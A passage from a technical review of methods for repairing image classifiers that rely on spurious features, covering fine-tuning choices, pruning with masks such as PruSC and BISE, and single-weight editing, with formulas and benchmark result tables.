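$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \mathbb{E}_t\,\big|\,1 - \mathcal{L}_{\text{cue}}(\theta(t))\,\big| + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\lVert \bar{e}_k^{\,\text{cue}} - \bar{e}_k^{\,\text{clean}} \big\rVert^2$$

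The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean images. The second takes the loss on images with the cue (here the box) at a random point on the line between the old weights and the current ones, and pushes that loss towards 1. This moves the network away from solutions that are linearly connected to the old one. For each of the $K$ classes, the third term pulls together the average embeddings with and without the cue.

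The second term only makes the new model different from the old one, and the third steers that difference towards ignoring the cue. Lubana and colleagues found that the method needs both. It also needs the old weights, examples from the original training data and a set of images without the cue, but not pairs of the same image with and without a box.

On CIFAR-10, the repaired network scored about 70% whether the box was absent, in its usual place or in a random place. The method was less successful on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, when 90% of the training images contained a cue. The repaired network still followed the cue on 46.0% of swapped pictures. All these cues were artificial, and Lubana and colleagues leave tests in more natural settings to future work.

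### Which layers to tune

Fine-tuning doesn't have to update the whole network. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, updated one block of neighbouring layers at a time and froze everything else. They found that the best block depends on how the new data differ from the old:

- For corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, tuning the first block worked best.
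- When the classes stayed the same but contained new kinds of object, such as different vegetables, a middle block worked best.
- For spurious correlations, where the images look the same but the relation between features and labels changes, tuning the last layer worked best.

Lee and colleagues also prove that, for some shifts and small data sets, tuning only the first layer of a two-layer linear network removes all the error, while tuning both layers doesn't. The problem can be seen in a network with one hidden unit, whose output is $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$ and whose three weights all start at 1. The correct output has changed to $2x_1 + x_2$, but $x_2$ is zero in every new example.

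| Weights tuned | Result | Output for $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ (correct: 2) | Output for $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | $b_1 = 2$ | 2 | 1 |
| Both layers | $v = b_1 = 1.41$ | 2 | 1.41 |
| Last layer | $v = 2$ | 2 | 2 |

All three repairs fit the new examples perfectly. When both layers change, however, the new $v$ no longer matches $b_2$, which training on the new data leaves unchanged. This is how feature distortion happens. Fine-tuning adjusts the layers to each other on the inputs used for training, which can worsen the network's output on other inputs.

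Lee and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of one part of a network trained on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned different parts to repair the network.

| Part damaged | Last layer tuned | Damaged part tuned | Whole network tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 33.7% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Second block | 34.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Third block | 62.0% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.3% |

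Tuning the last layer alone fully repaired the model only when the damage was in that layer. Tuning the whole network always performed close to the best choice except when the first block was damaged, so it is a reasonable option when the location of the damage is unknown.

Lee and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 on the biased training set, then fine-tuned it on a small set with groups of equal size. Tuning only the best single part of the network reached 89.9% on Waterbirds and 86.2% on CelebA, compared with 88.0% and 82.2% for tuning the whole network. Lee and colleagues call these average accuracies, but they are probably worst-group accuracies, because the unrepaired models scored 31.7% and 27.8%, well below chance for two classes. The difference on CelebA is clearer than the one on Waterbirds, which is small compared with the standard error of 1.2 points on each result.

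Finding the best part of the network to tune requires a separate fine-tuning run for each part, or five runs for a ResNet-50. Lee and colleagues also tried to automate the choice by giving higher learning rates to layers whose gradients were large relative to their weights. This method needs only one run and helped on several other distribution shifts, but on Waterbirds and CelebA it scored the same as tuning the whole network.

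Medical images may require tuning different layers. On tissue images from a hospital not seen in the main training, tuning only the first layer of a vision transformer gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for tuning the whole network and 90.1% for tuning only the last layer. Lee and colleagues attribute this to differences in lighting between hospitals. The experiment adapted a model to a new hospital rather than repairing a known shortcut, but it suggests that faults caused by scanners or slide preparation may be easier to correct near the input.

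### Memorising the minority examples

Longer training on a small group can also make a model worse. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues studied this in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), using generic pretrained networks that they trained on the benchmark tasks. They were not repairing finished models, but fine-tuning on a few minority examples carries the same risk.

They compared three ways of balancing the classes. Subsetting deletes examples from the larger class, upsampling draws more often from the smaller one, and upweighting gives more weight to the smaller class's loss. With either upsampling or upweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during long training and ended no better than without balancing.

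LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfit the minority group within the smaller class, which in CelebA is blond men. CelebA has 5.7 non-blond people for every blond one, so upsampling shows the network each blond man 5.7 times as often as each non-blond person. The network can memorise these few faces without learning what they have in common. The collapse was especially severe because the researchers trained until the loss was close to zero, which meant training on CelebA for about three times the usual number of steps. Well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent much of the collapse.

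Subsetting avoids repeating examples, but its effect depends on which class contains the minority examples. On CelebA, it keeps every blond man, which raises their share of the training data. On Waterbirds, it deletes more than two-thirds of the landbirds, leaving about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy rose on CelebA and fell on Waterbirds.

LaBonte and colleagues therefore propose a mixture that deletes some of the larger class and then draws from the two classes equally often. The best version for Waterbirds kept two landbirds for each waterbird and reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%. The best ratio for CivilComments was three to one (77.6%), while plain subsetting remained best for CelebA (74.1%). On all three benchmarks, selecting the method by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, led to the same choice as selecting it by worst-group accuracy.

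Hill and colleagues' explanation of the "free lunch" relies on the same collapse, but the two papers share several researchers, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

Using a larger model can also help, but only with suitable class balancing. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned networks with 3.4 million to 101 million weights. With suitable balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among models that fitted every training example and up to 40 points among those that didn't. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, larger models were no better or even worse, most clearly on CivilComments.

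LaBonte and colleagues compared the variance of each group's embeddings along the group's most variable direction. Even with balanced classes, minority examples were usually more spread out than majority examples in the same class. In most cases, the class with the greatest imbalance in spread also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups. They suggest that the imbalance may contribute to the gap, but they observed only that the two tend to occur together.

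### When deeper fine-tuning is worth trying

Fine-tuning more of the network is most justified when tests on a balanced set of new examples show that no last layer can decode the core feature well enough. If a last layer can decode it, as on Waterbirds and CelebA, tuning the whole network adds risk for little or no gain.

The corrected data should include examples in which the spurious feature is present and points to the wrong label. If nobody can find or make such examples, the training objective has to penalise reliance on the feature, as connectivity-based fine-tuning does.

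There also have to be enough of these examples. Lee and colleagues expect tuning more layers to help when the new data are plentiful, and in their tests on corrupted images, the advantage of tuning a single block shrank as the number of examples grew. Their results don't give a general threshold, so it is more practical to hold out some minority examples and use them to compare each fine-tuned version with last-layer retraining. The same held-out examples can show when to stop training, but an unbiased final measurement then requires a separate set.

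Low-rank adapters freeze a weight matrix $W$ and train two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 768 by 768 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, this means training 12,288 weights instead of 589,824. An adapter should therefore have less capacity to memorise a small data set, but it still trains on the same examples with the same loss. If nothing in the data contradicts the shortcut, there is no reason to expect an adapter to remove it.

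Developers should refit the last layer of each saved version before choosing between them, whatever part of the network they tune. Wang and colleagues point out that a network with low worst-group accuracy may still have the best features, and so become the best model after refitting. Developers who compare the versions before refitting could discard the one in which fine-tuning had worked.

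## Can pruning extract a subnetwork that ignores the spurious feature?

Fine-tuning changes the values of a network's weights. Pruning sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so it can only remove what the network has learned. If some weights carry information about the background and others about the bird, deleting the background weights should leave a subnetwork that classifies by the bird.

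Several research groups have extracted subnetworks that do much better on minority examples than the full network. Their experiments suggest that the data used to choose which weights to delete matter more than the deletion itself. Pruning a biased model just to make it smaller can lower its worst-group accuracy.

### How mask training works

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so trying every combination of weights to keep is impossible. Mask training instead treats the choice as an optimisation problem. It freezes every weight $w_i$, gives it an adjustable keep-score $\pi_i$, and trains only the scores. However, a mask consists of ones and zeros, so gradient descent, which needs quantities that can change by small amounts, cannot train it directly.

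Le and colleagues describe the usual solution. At each training step, the method adds random noise to every score and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\pi_i - \log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}\Big)\right)$$

Here $U_1$ and $U_2$ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\tau$ is a temperature. Low temperatures push $s_i$ close to 0 or 1. This is called Gumbel-sigmoid sampling, after the distribution of the noise. The mask keeps the weight for that step if $s_i$ is above 0.5, which happens with probability $\sigma(\pi_i)$. Le and colleagues start every score at 0.9, so each weight initially has a 71% chance of being kept. If its score falls to −2, the chance drops to 12%.

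The cut-off at 0.5 has no useful gradient, so the method uses a straight-through gradient:

$$m_i = \big[\mathbb{1}(s_i > 0.5) - s_i\big]_{\text{stop}} + s_i$$

The network computes its predictions with the weights $w_i m_i$. In that calculation the two $s_i$ terms cancel, so $m_i$ is exactly 1 or 0. The gradient calculation treats the bracket as a constant, so the gradient passes through $s_i$ as if there were no cut-off.

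The scores then change to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \sum_i \pi_i$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of a sparsity penalty. The penalty pushes every score down by the same amount at each step. A weight keeps a high score only if deleting it would raise the classification loss enough to push back. When training ends, the noise is no longer needed, and the subnetwork consists of the weights with positive scores.

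### Why ordinary pruning can hurt minority groups

Nothing in this loss distinguishes the bird from the background. This can go wrong in the earlier example, where the last layer has two weights, 1 for the bird's shape and 1.5 for the background. A mask can keep both weights or delete either one, and the table gives the average logistic loss for each choice.

| Weights kept | Background matches in 95% of examples | Background matches in 50% |
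|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Shape only | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Background only | 0.28 | 0.95 |

On the biased data, deleting either weight raises the loss, but deleting the weight for the bird's shape raises it less. A penalty just strong enough to remove one weight would therefore remove that one. On the balanced data, deleting the background weight lowers the loss even without a penalty.

The same problem can arise when developers prune a model only to save memory or computing time. They normally check average accuracy, which small groups hardly affect. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on how pruning affects bias and fairness. In this research, pruned networks often matched the original overall but did worse on under-represented groups and complex classes. Some were also more sensitive to changes in the data.

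De Moura Matos and colleagues tested pruning on coloured digits. They deleted the filters with the smallest weights, a common way to compress a network, and measured accuracy on a test set where colour no longer predicted the digit. The smaller network did not beat the original at any level of pruning, and accuracy fell much faster when they deleted filters at random. Pruning therefore does not automatically make a network less biased, and developers should measure each group's accuracy again after compressing a model.

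### From modular networks to minority examples

Mask training began as a way to study how networks are organised. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) used it to test whether different parts of a network handle different tasks. In their experiment, as Le and colleagues describe it, they removed one class from the data and trained a mask on the rest, so that the mask would remove weights needed only for the missing class. Accuracy fell sharply on that class but only slightly on the others. When they removed aeroplanes, the subnetwork often labelled aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

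Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied the technique to a network they had trained on coloured digits, where each digit usually had its own colour. They then trained a mask on data in which colour and digit were unrelated. The resulting subnetwork recognised the digits with high accuracy, although the full network relied heavily on colour. This was early evidence that a biased network can contain a much less biased one, but finding it required a balanced data set.

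Park, Lee and colleagues, in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (2023), asked what happens without balanced data. (They are a different team from the Park and colleagues who proposed embedding regularisation.) They analysed a linear classifier with one core feature that always matches the label and many spurious features that each match it with probability $p$. If the mask keeps the core weight with probability $q_{\text{core}}$ and spurious weight $i$ with probability $q_i$, the error on the training distribution is at most

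$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\big(q_{\text{core}} + (2p-1)\sum_i \alpha_i q_i\big)^2}{4\sum_i \alpha_i^2 + 1}\right)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the size of spurious weight $i$ relative to the core weight. When $p$ is above one half, keeping spurious weights makes this limit smaller, so training has a reason to keep them. On test data with $p = 0.5$, the factor $2p-1$ is zero and the spurious weights no longer help. These are upper limits on the error and not the error itself, so the result explains why pruning might fail without proving that it must.

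The analysis also points to a remedy. The two limits become equal if counterexamples, in which the spurious features point to the wrong label, replace a share $1 - 1/(2p)$ of the training data. For a 95% correlation, that share is 47%. Park and colleagues approximate this by finding the existing minority examples and drawing them more often. Their method, Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning, works as follows:

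1. Train an auxiliary model with a loss that emphasises easy examples, so that it relies strongly on the shortcut, and collect the training examples it gets wrong.
2. Train the main network in the standard way and freeze it.
3. Train a mask, giving extra weight to the collected mistakes. A contrastive loss also pulls the embeddings of these examples towards those of other examples in the same class.
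4. Delete the weights outside the mask and fine-tune the rest with the same losses.

Park and colleagues argue that mask training is unlikely to memorise these few examples, because the sparsity penalty limits the network and each step uses a new random mask.

On coloured digits with 0.5% minority examples, Park and colleagues' method reached 93.4% accuracy on a balanced test set, compared with 62.4% for standard training and 61.0% for Zhang and colleagues' method given the same biased data. Park and colleagues also measured how much each part of their method contributed, using coloured digits with 1% minority examples. They deliberately chose an optimiser that gave a weak baseline.

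| Training signal | Without pruning | With pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 43.1% | 50.3% |
| Extra weight on mistakes | 73.2% | 84.8% |
| Extra weight and contrastive loss | 79.3% | 88.0% |

The 50.3% result used the extra weight during mask training but not during fine-tuning. Pruning adds 7 to 12 points in each row, while the extra weight on mistakes adds 30 points without pruning and about 35 with it. Results on CelebA were similar. Worst-group accuracy was 47.0% after standard training, 67.9% with the new losses but no pruning, and 79.3% with both, while average accuracy fell from 97.8% to 94.5%. Pruning helped in these tests, but most of the improvement came from changing how much each example counted in training.

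The result also depends on how well the auxiliary model finds minority examples. In corrupted CIFAR-10, each class of photograph usually has its own type of damage, such as blur or fog. On this dataset, 86% of the collected mistakes were minority examples, and the repaired model reached 41.6% accuracy. When Park and colleagues instead used an ordinary model stopped early, only 20% of its mistakes were minority examples. Accuracy fell to 36.2%, still higher than the 28.0% from standard training.

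### PruSC: clusters in place of mistakes

Le and colleagues wanted a method for a finished model that makes too few training errors to reveal the minority examples. Their method, PruSC (short for Pruning Spurious Correlations), looks for these examples in the embeddings. It assumes that inputs with the same spurious feature lie close together there, even though training never used labels for that feature. The procedure has five steps:

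1. Run the training data through the frozen network and sort the embeddings into eight clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points.
2. Assign a cluster to a class if at least 90% of its members belong to that class. Treat all other clusters as neutral.
3. Build a smaller training set with the same number of examples from each class, about 10% of the data in total.
4. Train a mask on this set with cross-entropy, the sparsity penalty and a contrastive loss.
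5. Delete the weights outside the mask and fine-tune the rest on the same set for two to five epochs, using cross-entropy alone.

Step 3 favours unusual examples. For each class, it first takes every example that landed in another class's cluster, such as a blond man among non-blond men. It then fills the quota by drawing equally from the class's own clusters and the neutral ones. Suppose the quota is 3,500 blond people, 500 blond people are in non-blond clusters, and there are two blond clusters and one neutral cluster. The method takes those 500, then draws 1,000 blond people from each of the other three clusters. It therefore draws as many examples from small clusters as from large ones, which should bring the hidden groups closer to equal size.

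The contrastive loss breaks up the clusters. For an example with embedding $z$, called the anchor, the method picks $P$ positives, which have the same class but come from other clusters, and $N$ negatives, which come from the anchor's own cluster whatever their class. The loss is

$$\ell_{\text{con}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{P} \log \frac{\exp(z\cdot z_i^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_{p=1}^{P}\exp(z\cdot z_p^{+}/\tau) + \sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp(z\cdot z_n^{-}/\tau)}$$

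where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the embeddings of positives and negatives. With one of each and a temperature of 0.5, the loss is 1.62 if the anchor's similarity is 0.2 to the positive and 0.9 to the negative. If the similarities are the other way round, it is 0.22. To lower the loss, the mask has to delete weights that place a blond woman near other women and keep those that place her near blond people from other clusters.

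Le and colleagues use CelebA to support the assumption about clusters. With eight clusters, 97.3% of the images matched the majority gender of their cluster and 97.0% matched its majority hair colour. These figures may be weaker evidence than they seem, because they may come from the smaller CelebA training set listed in the paper's appendix. That set has 74,560 images and includes only 1,558 non-blond women, while the standard set has 71,629 such women. Most blond people in the smaller set are women and almost all non-blond people are men, so clusters that followed hair colour perfectly would match gender in 96.4% of cases. The plots of the embeddings are better support, because they show bearded people and young people in separate areas within the non-blond class.

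Clusters also worked better than true group labels. PruSC reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 84.8% when Le and colleagues used the two genders as the clusters and fitted the repair on group-balanced data. Worst-group accuracy was 64.9% when they used the mistakes of an early checkpoint instead of clusters. They suggest that the contrastive loss works best when its examples come from clusters in the embeddings it is meant to change. Results varied little with eight or more clusters, but were unstable and usually worse with fewer.

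### Does the pruning do the work?

PruSC combines a new training set, a contrastive loss, pruning and fine-tuning. To find out which of these helped, Le and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using a ResNet-18 on CelebA.

| Repair | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 50.2% |
| Full PruSC | 90.1% | 89.6% |
| Plain pruning, then fine-tuning | 91.5% | 41.8% |
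| Contrastive pruning, no fine-tuning | 89.6% | 43.7% |
| Contrastive loss in both pruning and fine-tuning | 83.7% | 67.7% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network, no pruning | 87.9% | 78.9% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer, no pruning | 83.8% | 79.5% |

Fine-tuning on the new training set, without any pruning, accounts for 29 of the 39 points that PruSC gains. The mask and its contrastive loss add 11, but without fine-tuning afterward, the subnetwork does worse on its worst group than the original model.

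Plain pruning gives the strangest result in the table. Fine-tuning raises worst-group accuracy to 78.9% in the full network, but the same fine-tuning leaves it at 41.8% after plain pruning. Le and colleagues conclude that the contrastive loss is needed to find the right subnetwork, but they don't explain why fine-tuning helps the pruned network so little. Perhaps plain pruning deletes weights that the minority groups depend on, as in the two-weight example, and a few epochs aren't enough to replace them.

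The comparison also lacks a useful control, because Le and colleagues never trained the full network with the contrastive loss first and then fine-tuned it with cross-entropy alone. They applied both losses to the full network at the same time, which gave 67.4%, but that combination also worked badly after pruning. The extra 11 points could therefore come from deleting weights or from improving the embeddings in a separate stage. The results have no error margins, and if the ablation used the smaller CelebA training set, they aren't directly comparable with other CelebA figures.

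The share of weights removed also matters. PruSC did best on CelebA when it removed about 40% to 50% of them. Average accuracy changed little until the share passed 70%, while worst-group accuracy varied much more. Beyond 70%, both fell, apparently because too few weights remained for the task. A developer who chose the share by average accuracy alone could easily pick one that gives poor worst-group accuracy.

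### Subnetworks that need no fine-tuning

Other researchers report good subnetworks in which every remaining weight keeps its original value. Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, attach a second classifier to the embeddings and train it to predict the spurious feature, such as the background colour. They then train a mask with the objective

$$J = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \gamma\, I(\hat{b}, b)$$

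where $b$ is the true value of the spurious feature, $\hat{b}$ is the second classifier's prediction and $I$ is their mutual information, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. The mask therefore has to keep weights that help with the task while making the spurious feature harder to predict. On coloured digits, the subnetwork scored 97.8% with $\gamma = 10$ but 23.3% with $\gamma = 200$, so pushing too hard against the spurious feature can destroy the task as well.

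On CelebA, this method raised accuracy on balanced test data from 80.4% to 87.1% by deleting about half of the weights. The second classifier could then predict gender only at chance level, down from 72.2% accuracy before pruning. However, Nahon and colleagues trained their masks on balanced data, which someone repairing a deployed model may not have.

De Moura Matos and colleagues try to remove that requirement with Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE), which trains the mask on the original biased data. It scores whole filters or neurons instead of single weights, so a ResNet-18 needs only 3,840 scores. The main steps are:

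1. Give every filter a score of zero, so that the mask keeps all of them at first.
2. Train the second classifier to predict the spurious feature from the embeddings.
3. Update the scores to reduce the task loss and the mutual information, while continuing to train the second classifier.
4. Lower the temperature every ten epochs until the choice of filters settles, then delete those with negative scores.

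BISE relies on the same kind of straight-through gradient, but without random noise. The important change is that it reweights the task loss. With $C$ classes and a share $\rho$ of examples that follow the correlation, each majority example gets a weight of $1/(C\rho)$ and each minority example a weight of $(C-1)/(C(1-\rho))$. For ten digits and a 99% correlation, each minority example counts 891 times as much as a majority example. On CelebA, each of the four groups gets a quarter of the total weight. BISE therefore doesn't need a balanced data set, but this weighting requires a spurious-feature label for every training example.

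The table shows accuracy on test data without the correlation, except in the last row, which shows worst-group accuracy. The percentages in the first column show how often the spurious feature matched the label in training.

| Data | Original model | BISE subnetwork | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 99% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Coloured digits, 99.7% | 66.1% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
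| Coloured digits, 99.9% | 10.0% | 15.7% | 60.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 95% | 47.2% | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 99.5% | 22.0% | 21.9% | 34.2% |
| Digits with two background colours | 58.2% | 60.3% | 70.6% |
| CelebA | 76.5% | 89.7% | 91.8% |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 59.6% | 80.4% | 81.0% |

Several subnetworks improve greatly without changing the remaining weights. Part of the CivilComments gain comes from choosing the best mask on validation data, since the mask from the last training step reached only 67.9%. On CelebA, the last mask did as well as the chosen one.

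BISE deleted about 21% of the weights for digits with a 99% correlation, 68% on CelebA and more than 80% on corrupted CIFAR-10. The 40% to 50% that suited PruSC is therefore not a general rule.

De Moura Matos and colleagues also tested the effects of the group weights and the mutual information term in the objective, again on digits with a 99% correlation. The subnetwork scored 91.9% with neither, 96.0% with the group weights alone, 91.1% with the mutual information term alone, and 96.1% with both. The mutual information term led the mask to delete more of the network but did little for accuracy. The improvement again came mainly from the group weights, which change how much the minority examples count.

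The method can also run without labels for the spurious feature by using the predictions of a model trained for one epoch instead. This gave 87.5% on CelebA, but De Moura Matos and colleagues averaged their three best runs, so a developer would probably get a lower figure.

### Why BISE and PruSC disagree about fine-tuning

BISE's CelebA result seems to contradict the 43.7% that Le and colleagues measured for a subnetwork without fine-tuning. They wrote that earlier work on subnetworks also needed retraining or fine-tuning, but Nahon and colleagues' results don't fit that description either.

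Part of the gap arises because the 43.7% is accuracy on the worst group, while BISE's 89.7% is an average over balanced test data. If the four groups count equally, worst-group accuracy could be as low as 59% with that average. But this difference can't explain the whole gap. The balanced average that Le and colleagues report for their subnetwork without fine-tuning is only 74.4%, lower than the roughly 82% of their original model. BISE also improved worst-group accuracy on CivilComments.

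The size of the deleted pieces is an unlikely explanation. PruSC deletes single weights and BISE deletes filters, but Nahon and colleagues tried both on CelebA and got almost the same accuracy (87.1% and 87.0%). General damage from pruning is also unlikely, because Le and colleagues' subnetwork kept an average accuracy of 89.6% and failed mainly on people who broke the correlation.

The most likely explanation is that the two methods train their masks with different information. BISE uses a label for the spurious feature on every training example and gives all groups equal influence. PruSC has no such labels, and its training set has equal classes but only roughly balanced groups. Its contrastive loss changes how the embeddings are arranged, but the last layer may still give too much weight to what remains of the spurious feature, which fine-tuning can correct. A direct way to test this explanation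 would be to train PruSC's mask on group-balanced data and skip the fine-tuning. Le and colleagues ran an experiment with true group labels, but they also fine-tuned the model.

The two results are therefore compatible. A mask alone can be enough when the developer has group labels or balanced data, but otherwise the remaining weights probably need to be adjusted. Even with labels, fine-tuning improved BISE's accuracy on every data set, by 0.6 to 45 points.

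The labels that BISE needs could also be used to refit the last layer, a simpler repair that De Moura Matos and colleagues don't include in their comparisons. On a four-group version of CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues reached 81.8% with their version of Deep Feature Reweighting, slightly more than BISE with fine-tuning. The two papers used different starting models, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to prefer pruning for accuracy alone. Pruning does make the model smaller, and on CelebA, BISE cut the calculations needed for each image by more than half.

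### When there is no good subnetwork to find

Since a mask can't create new weights, it depends even more than fine-tuning on what the network has already learned. When the colour matched the digit in 99.9% of the training images, the original network did no better than guessing on balanced test data. BISE raised its accuracy only to 15.7%. Nahon and colleagues, who used balanced data to find their masks, reached 22.3% at the same level of correlation. The network had probably learned too little about the shapes of the digits for any mask to help much. Fine-tuning the BISE subnetwork raised its accuracy to 60.5%, but the results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 9.4 points).

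An experiment by Nahon and colleagues suggests that mask training on balanced data relies on digit features the network learned in standard training, rather than teaching it the task anew, even though choosing among so many possible subnetworks is itself a kind of learning. They stopped standard training on coloured digits at different points and trained a mask each time. Within the first epoch, the network had learned only the colours, and mask training found no useful subnetwork. After ten epochs, the subnetwork reached about 46%, and after full training about 98%.

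In other cases a good subnetwork seems to exist, but biased data aren't enough to find it. On corrupted CIFAR-10 with a 99.5% correlation, Nahon and colleagues raised accuracy from 20.5% to 52.0% with a mask trained on balanced data. Using only biased data, BISE started from a similar ResNet-18 at 22.0% and ended at 21.9%. Only about one training image in 200 broke the correlation, and weighting those images very heavily didn't make up for how few there were. Failed mask training therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks the core feature. The decoding test on balanced examples is a better check and much simpler to run.

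Ignoring several spurious features at once is even harder. In the digits with two background colours, one colour matched the digit in 99% of training images and the other in 95%. De Moura Matos and colleagues found that BISE raised accuracy on images where both colours were misleading only from 5.2% to 7.7%, or to 13.7% with fine-tuning. Nahon and colleagues' method made accuracy much more even across groups, at between 35% and 40% in each, but lowered the average from 58.9% to 36.4%.

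Even a subnetwork that relies less on the spurious feature may still encode it. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained a new classifier to read the background colour from the embeddings of a network repaired with BISE. The classifier was right 82.1% of the time, compared with 97.6% on the original network's embeddings and 10% for guessing. The subnetwork relied less on colour to identify the digit, but its embeddings kept most of the information about colour. Fine-tuning it later on biased data could make it rely on colour again.

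## Can single weights or internal directions be edited instead?

Editing changes much less of the network than mask training, which selects which of thousands or millions of weights to delete. A developer who knows the spurious feature finds where the network represents it, then changes one weight or removes one direction from the embeddings. The edit itself takes almost no computing time, and the developer can undo it by restoring the old values.

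On some image benchmarks, these edits do about as well on the worst group as last-layer retraining. They also suit large language models, because few developers could afford to pretrain one again. Finding the right weight or direction is difficult, and usually takes labelled data or a person's judgement.

### Editing a single weight

Hakemi and colleagues treat the spurious feature as a hidden class. A bird classifier has no output for "water background", but its embeddings may contain enough information to predict one. The repair uses this in four steps:

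1. Copy the network, give the copy a new last layer that predicts the spurious feature, and train only that layer.
2. Score every connection into the new layer by how closely it is tied to the spurious feature.
3. Take the highest-scoring connection and find the weight on the same embedding value in the original model.
4. Replace that weight with a value calculated from the other weights.

The score of connection $e$ for class $c$ in step 2 is

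$$\Gamma_c(e) = \frac{H(G(e))}{H(A(e))}\; G_c(e)\, A_c(e)$$

where $A_c(e)$ is the total activation the connection receives from examples of class $c$, and $G_c(e)$ is the total size of the loss gradients for those examples. $H$ is entropy, which is high when the totals are spread evenly over the classes. A connection that is active almost only for water backgrounds has a low $H(A)$ and so a high score. If 90% of its activation comes from water and 10% from land, $H(A)$ is 0.47 bits, and the fraction is about twice as large as for a connection with an even split. The aim is a connection that matters for the spurious feature and for little else.

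In step 4, the new value of weight $w_j$ is

$$f(w_j) = -\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j}$$

where $w$ is the list of all weights for one class. This turns the classifier's decision plane at a right angle to its old position. Suppose the weights are 3 and 1, and the developer edits the 3. The squared length $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is 10, so the new weight is $-(10 - 9 + 1)/3 = -2/3$. The vector perpendicular to the plane of $y = 3x_1 + x_2 + b$ is $(3, 1, -1)$, and after the edit it is $(-2/3, 1, -1)$. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up gives $-2 + 1 + 1 = 0$, so they are at right angles.

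A full turn is often too much, because the same connection may also help with the real task. Hakemi and colleagues therefore mix the new value with the old one, using a neutralisation rate $r$ between 0 and 1:

$$w_j^{\text{new}} = r\,f(w_j) + (1-r)\,w_j$$

With a rate of 0.5, the weight of 3 becomes about 1.17.

After the full turn, the weight in the example is −2/3, so the score still depends on $x_1$, but in the opposite direction. This contradicts Hakemi and colleagues' argument that the classifier can no longer discriminate along the edited dimension. The formula gives a weight of exactly zero when $r = w_j^2/(\lVert w\rVert^2 + 1)$, which is 0.82 in the example. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 weights per class, and any one of them is usually a tiny part of the total. If $w_j$ is 0.2 and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is 4, the weight reaches zero at a rate of 0.008, and a rate of 0.13 changes it to about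 −3. The best rates were 13 for Waterbirds and 65 for CelebA, presumably percentages. At such rates, the edit probably gives a background signal one strongly negative weight, which cancels what many other weights contribute. That would explain how changing so little can have such a large effect.

### How well the single-weight edit works

Hakemi and colleagues tested the edit with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. In their MetaShift test, the training pictures show dogs with benches and bikes and cats with sofas and beds, while the test pictures show both animals with shelves. The averages below are calculated from their reported gaps, and the last column gives their figures for Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR).

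| Data set | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, edited | Average, edited | Worst group, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3% | 93.2% | 95.1% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 48.8% | 84.9% | 90.3% | 88.3% |
| MetaShift | 62.1% | 78.3% | 78.4% | 72.8% |

"Single-weight" here means one weight per class, so the method edits two weights in a two-class model. The edit matches DFR on Waterbirds and beats it on MetaShift, but scores 3.4 points lower on CelebA. Hakemi and colleagues plotted the embeddings and found the spurious feature more entangled with the others on CelebA, which fits both the lower score and the higher rate.

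Hakemi and colleagues' comparison lists the wrong worst-group accuracy for Just Train Twice on CelebA. It gives 88.0%, with a gap of 6.9 points to the average, but *Just Train Twice* reports 88.0% as the average and 81.1% as the worst-group accuracy, which is 6.9 points lower. The error makes Hakemi and colleagues' own 84.9% look worse than the Just Train Twice result when it is better.

They also edited vision transformers. Worst-group accuracy rose from 89.3% to 93.6% on Waterbirds and from 94.1% to 95.4% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by less than a point. The CelebA result provides little evidence about badly biased models, because that model had hardly any fault to repair. Its worst-group accuracy before the edit was already higher than the 92.2% that Izmailov and colleagues got from their best CelebA network after refitting.

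Hakemi and colleagues trained a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, then tried to remove one digit at a time from what it had learned. The method worked for every digit except 3. They suspect that 3 has no high-level features of its own because it shares them with 8. If a background shares its features with the bird in the same way, editing a single weight will not separate the two.

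### Does the edit need group labels?

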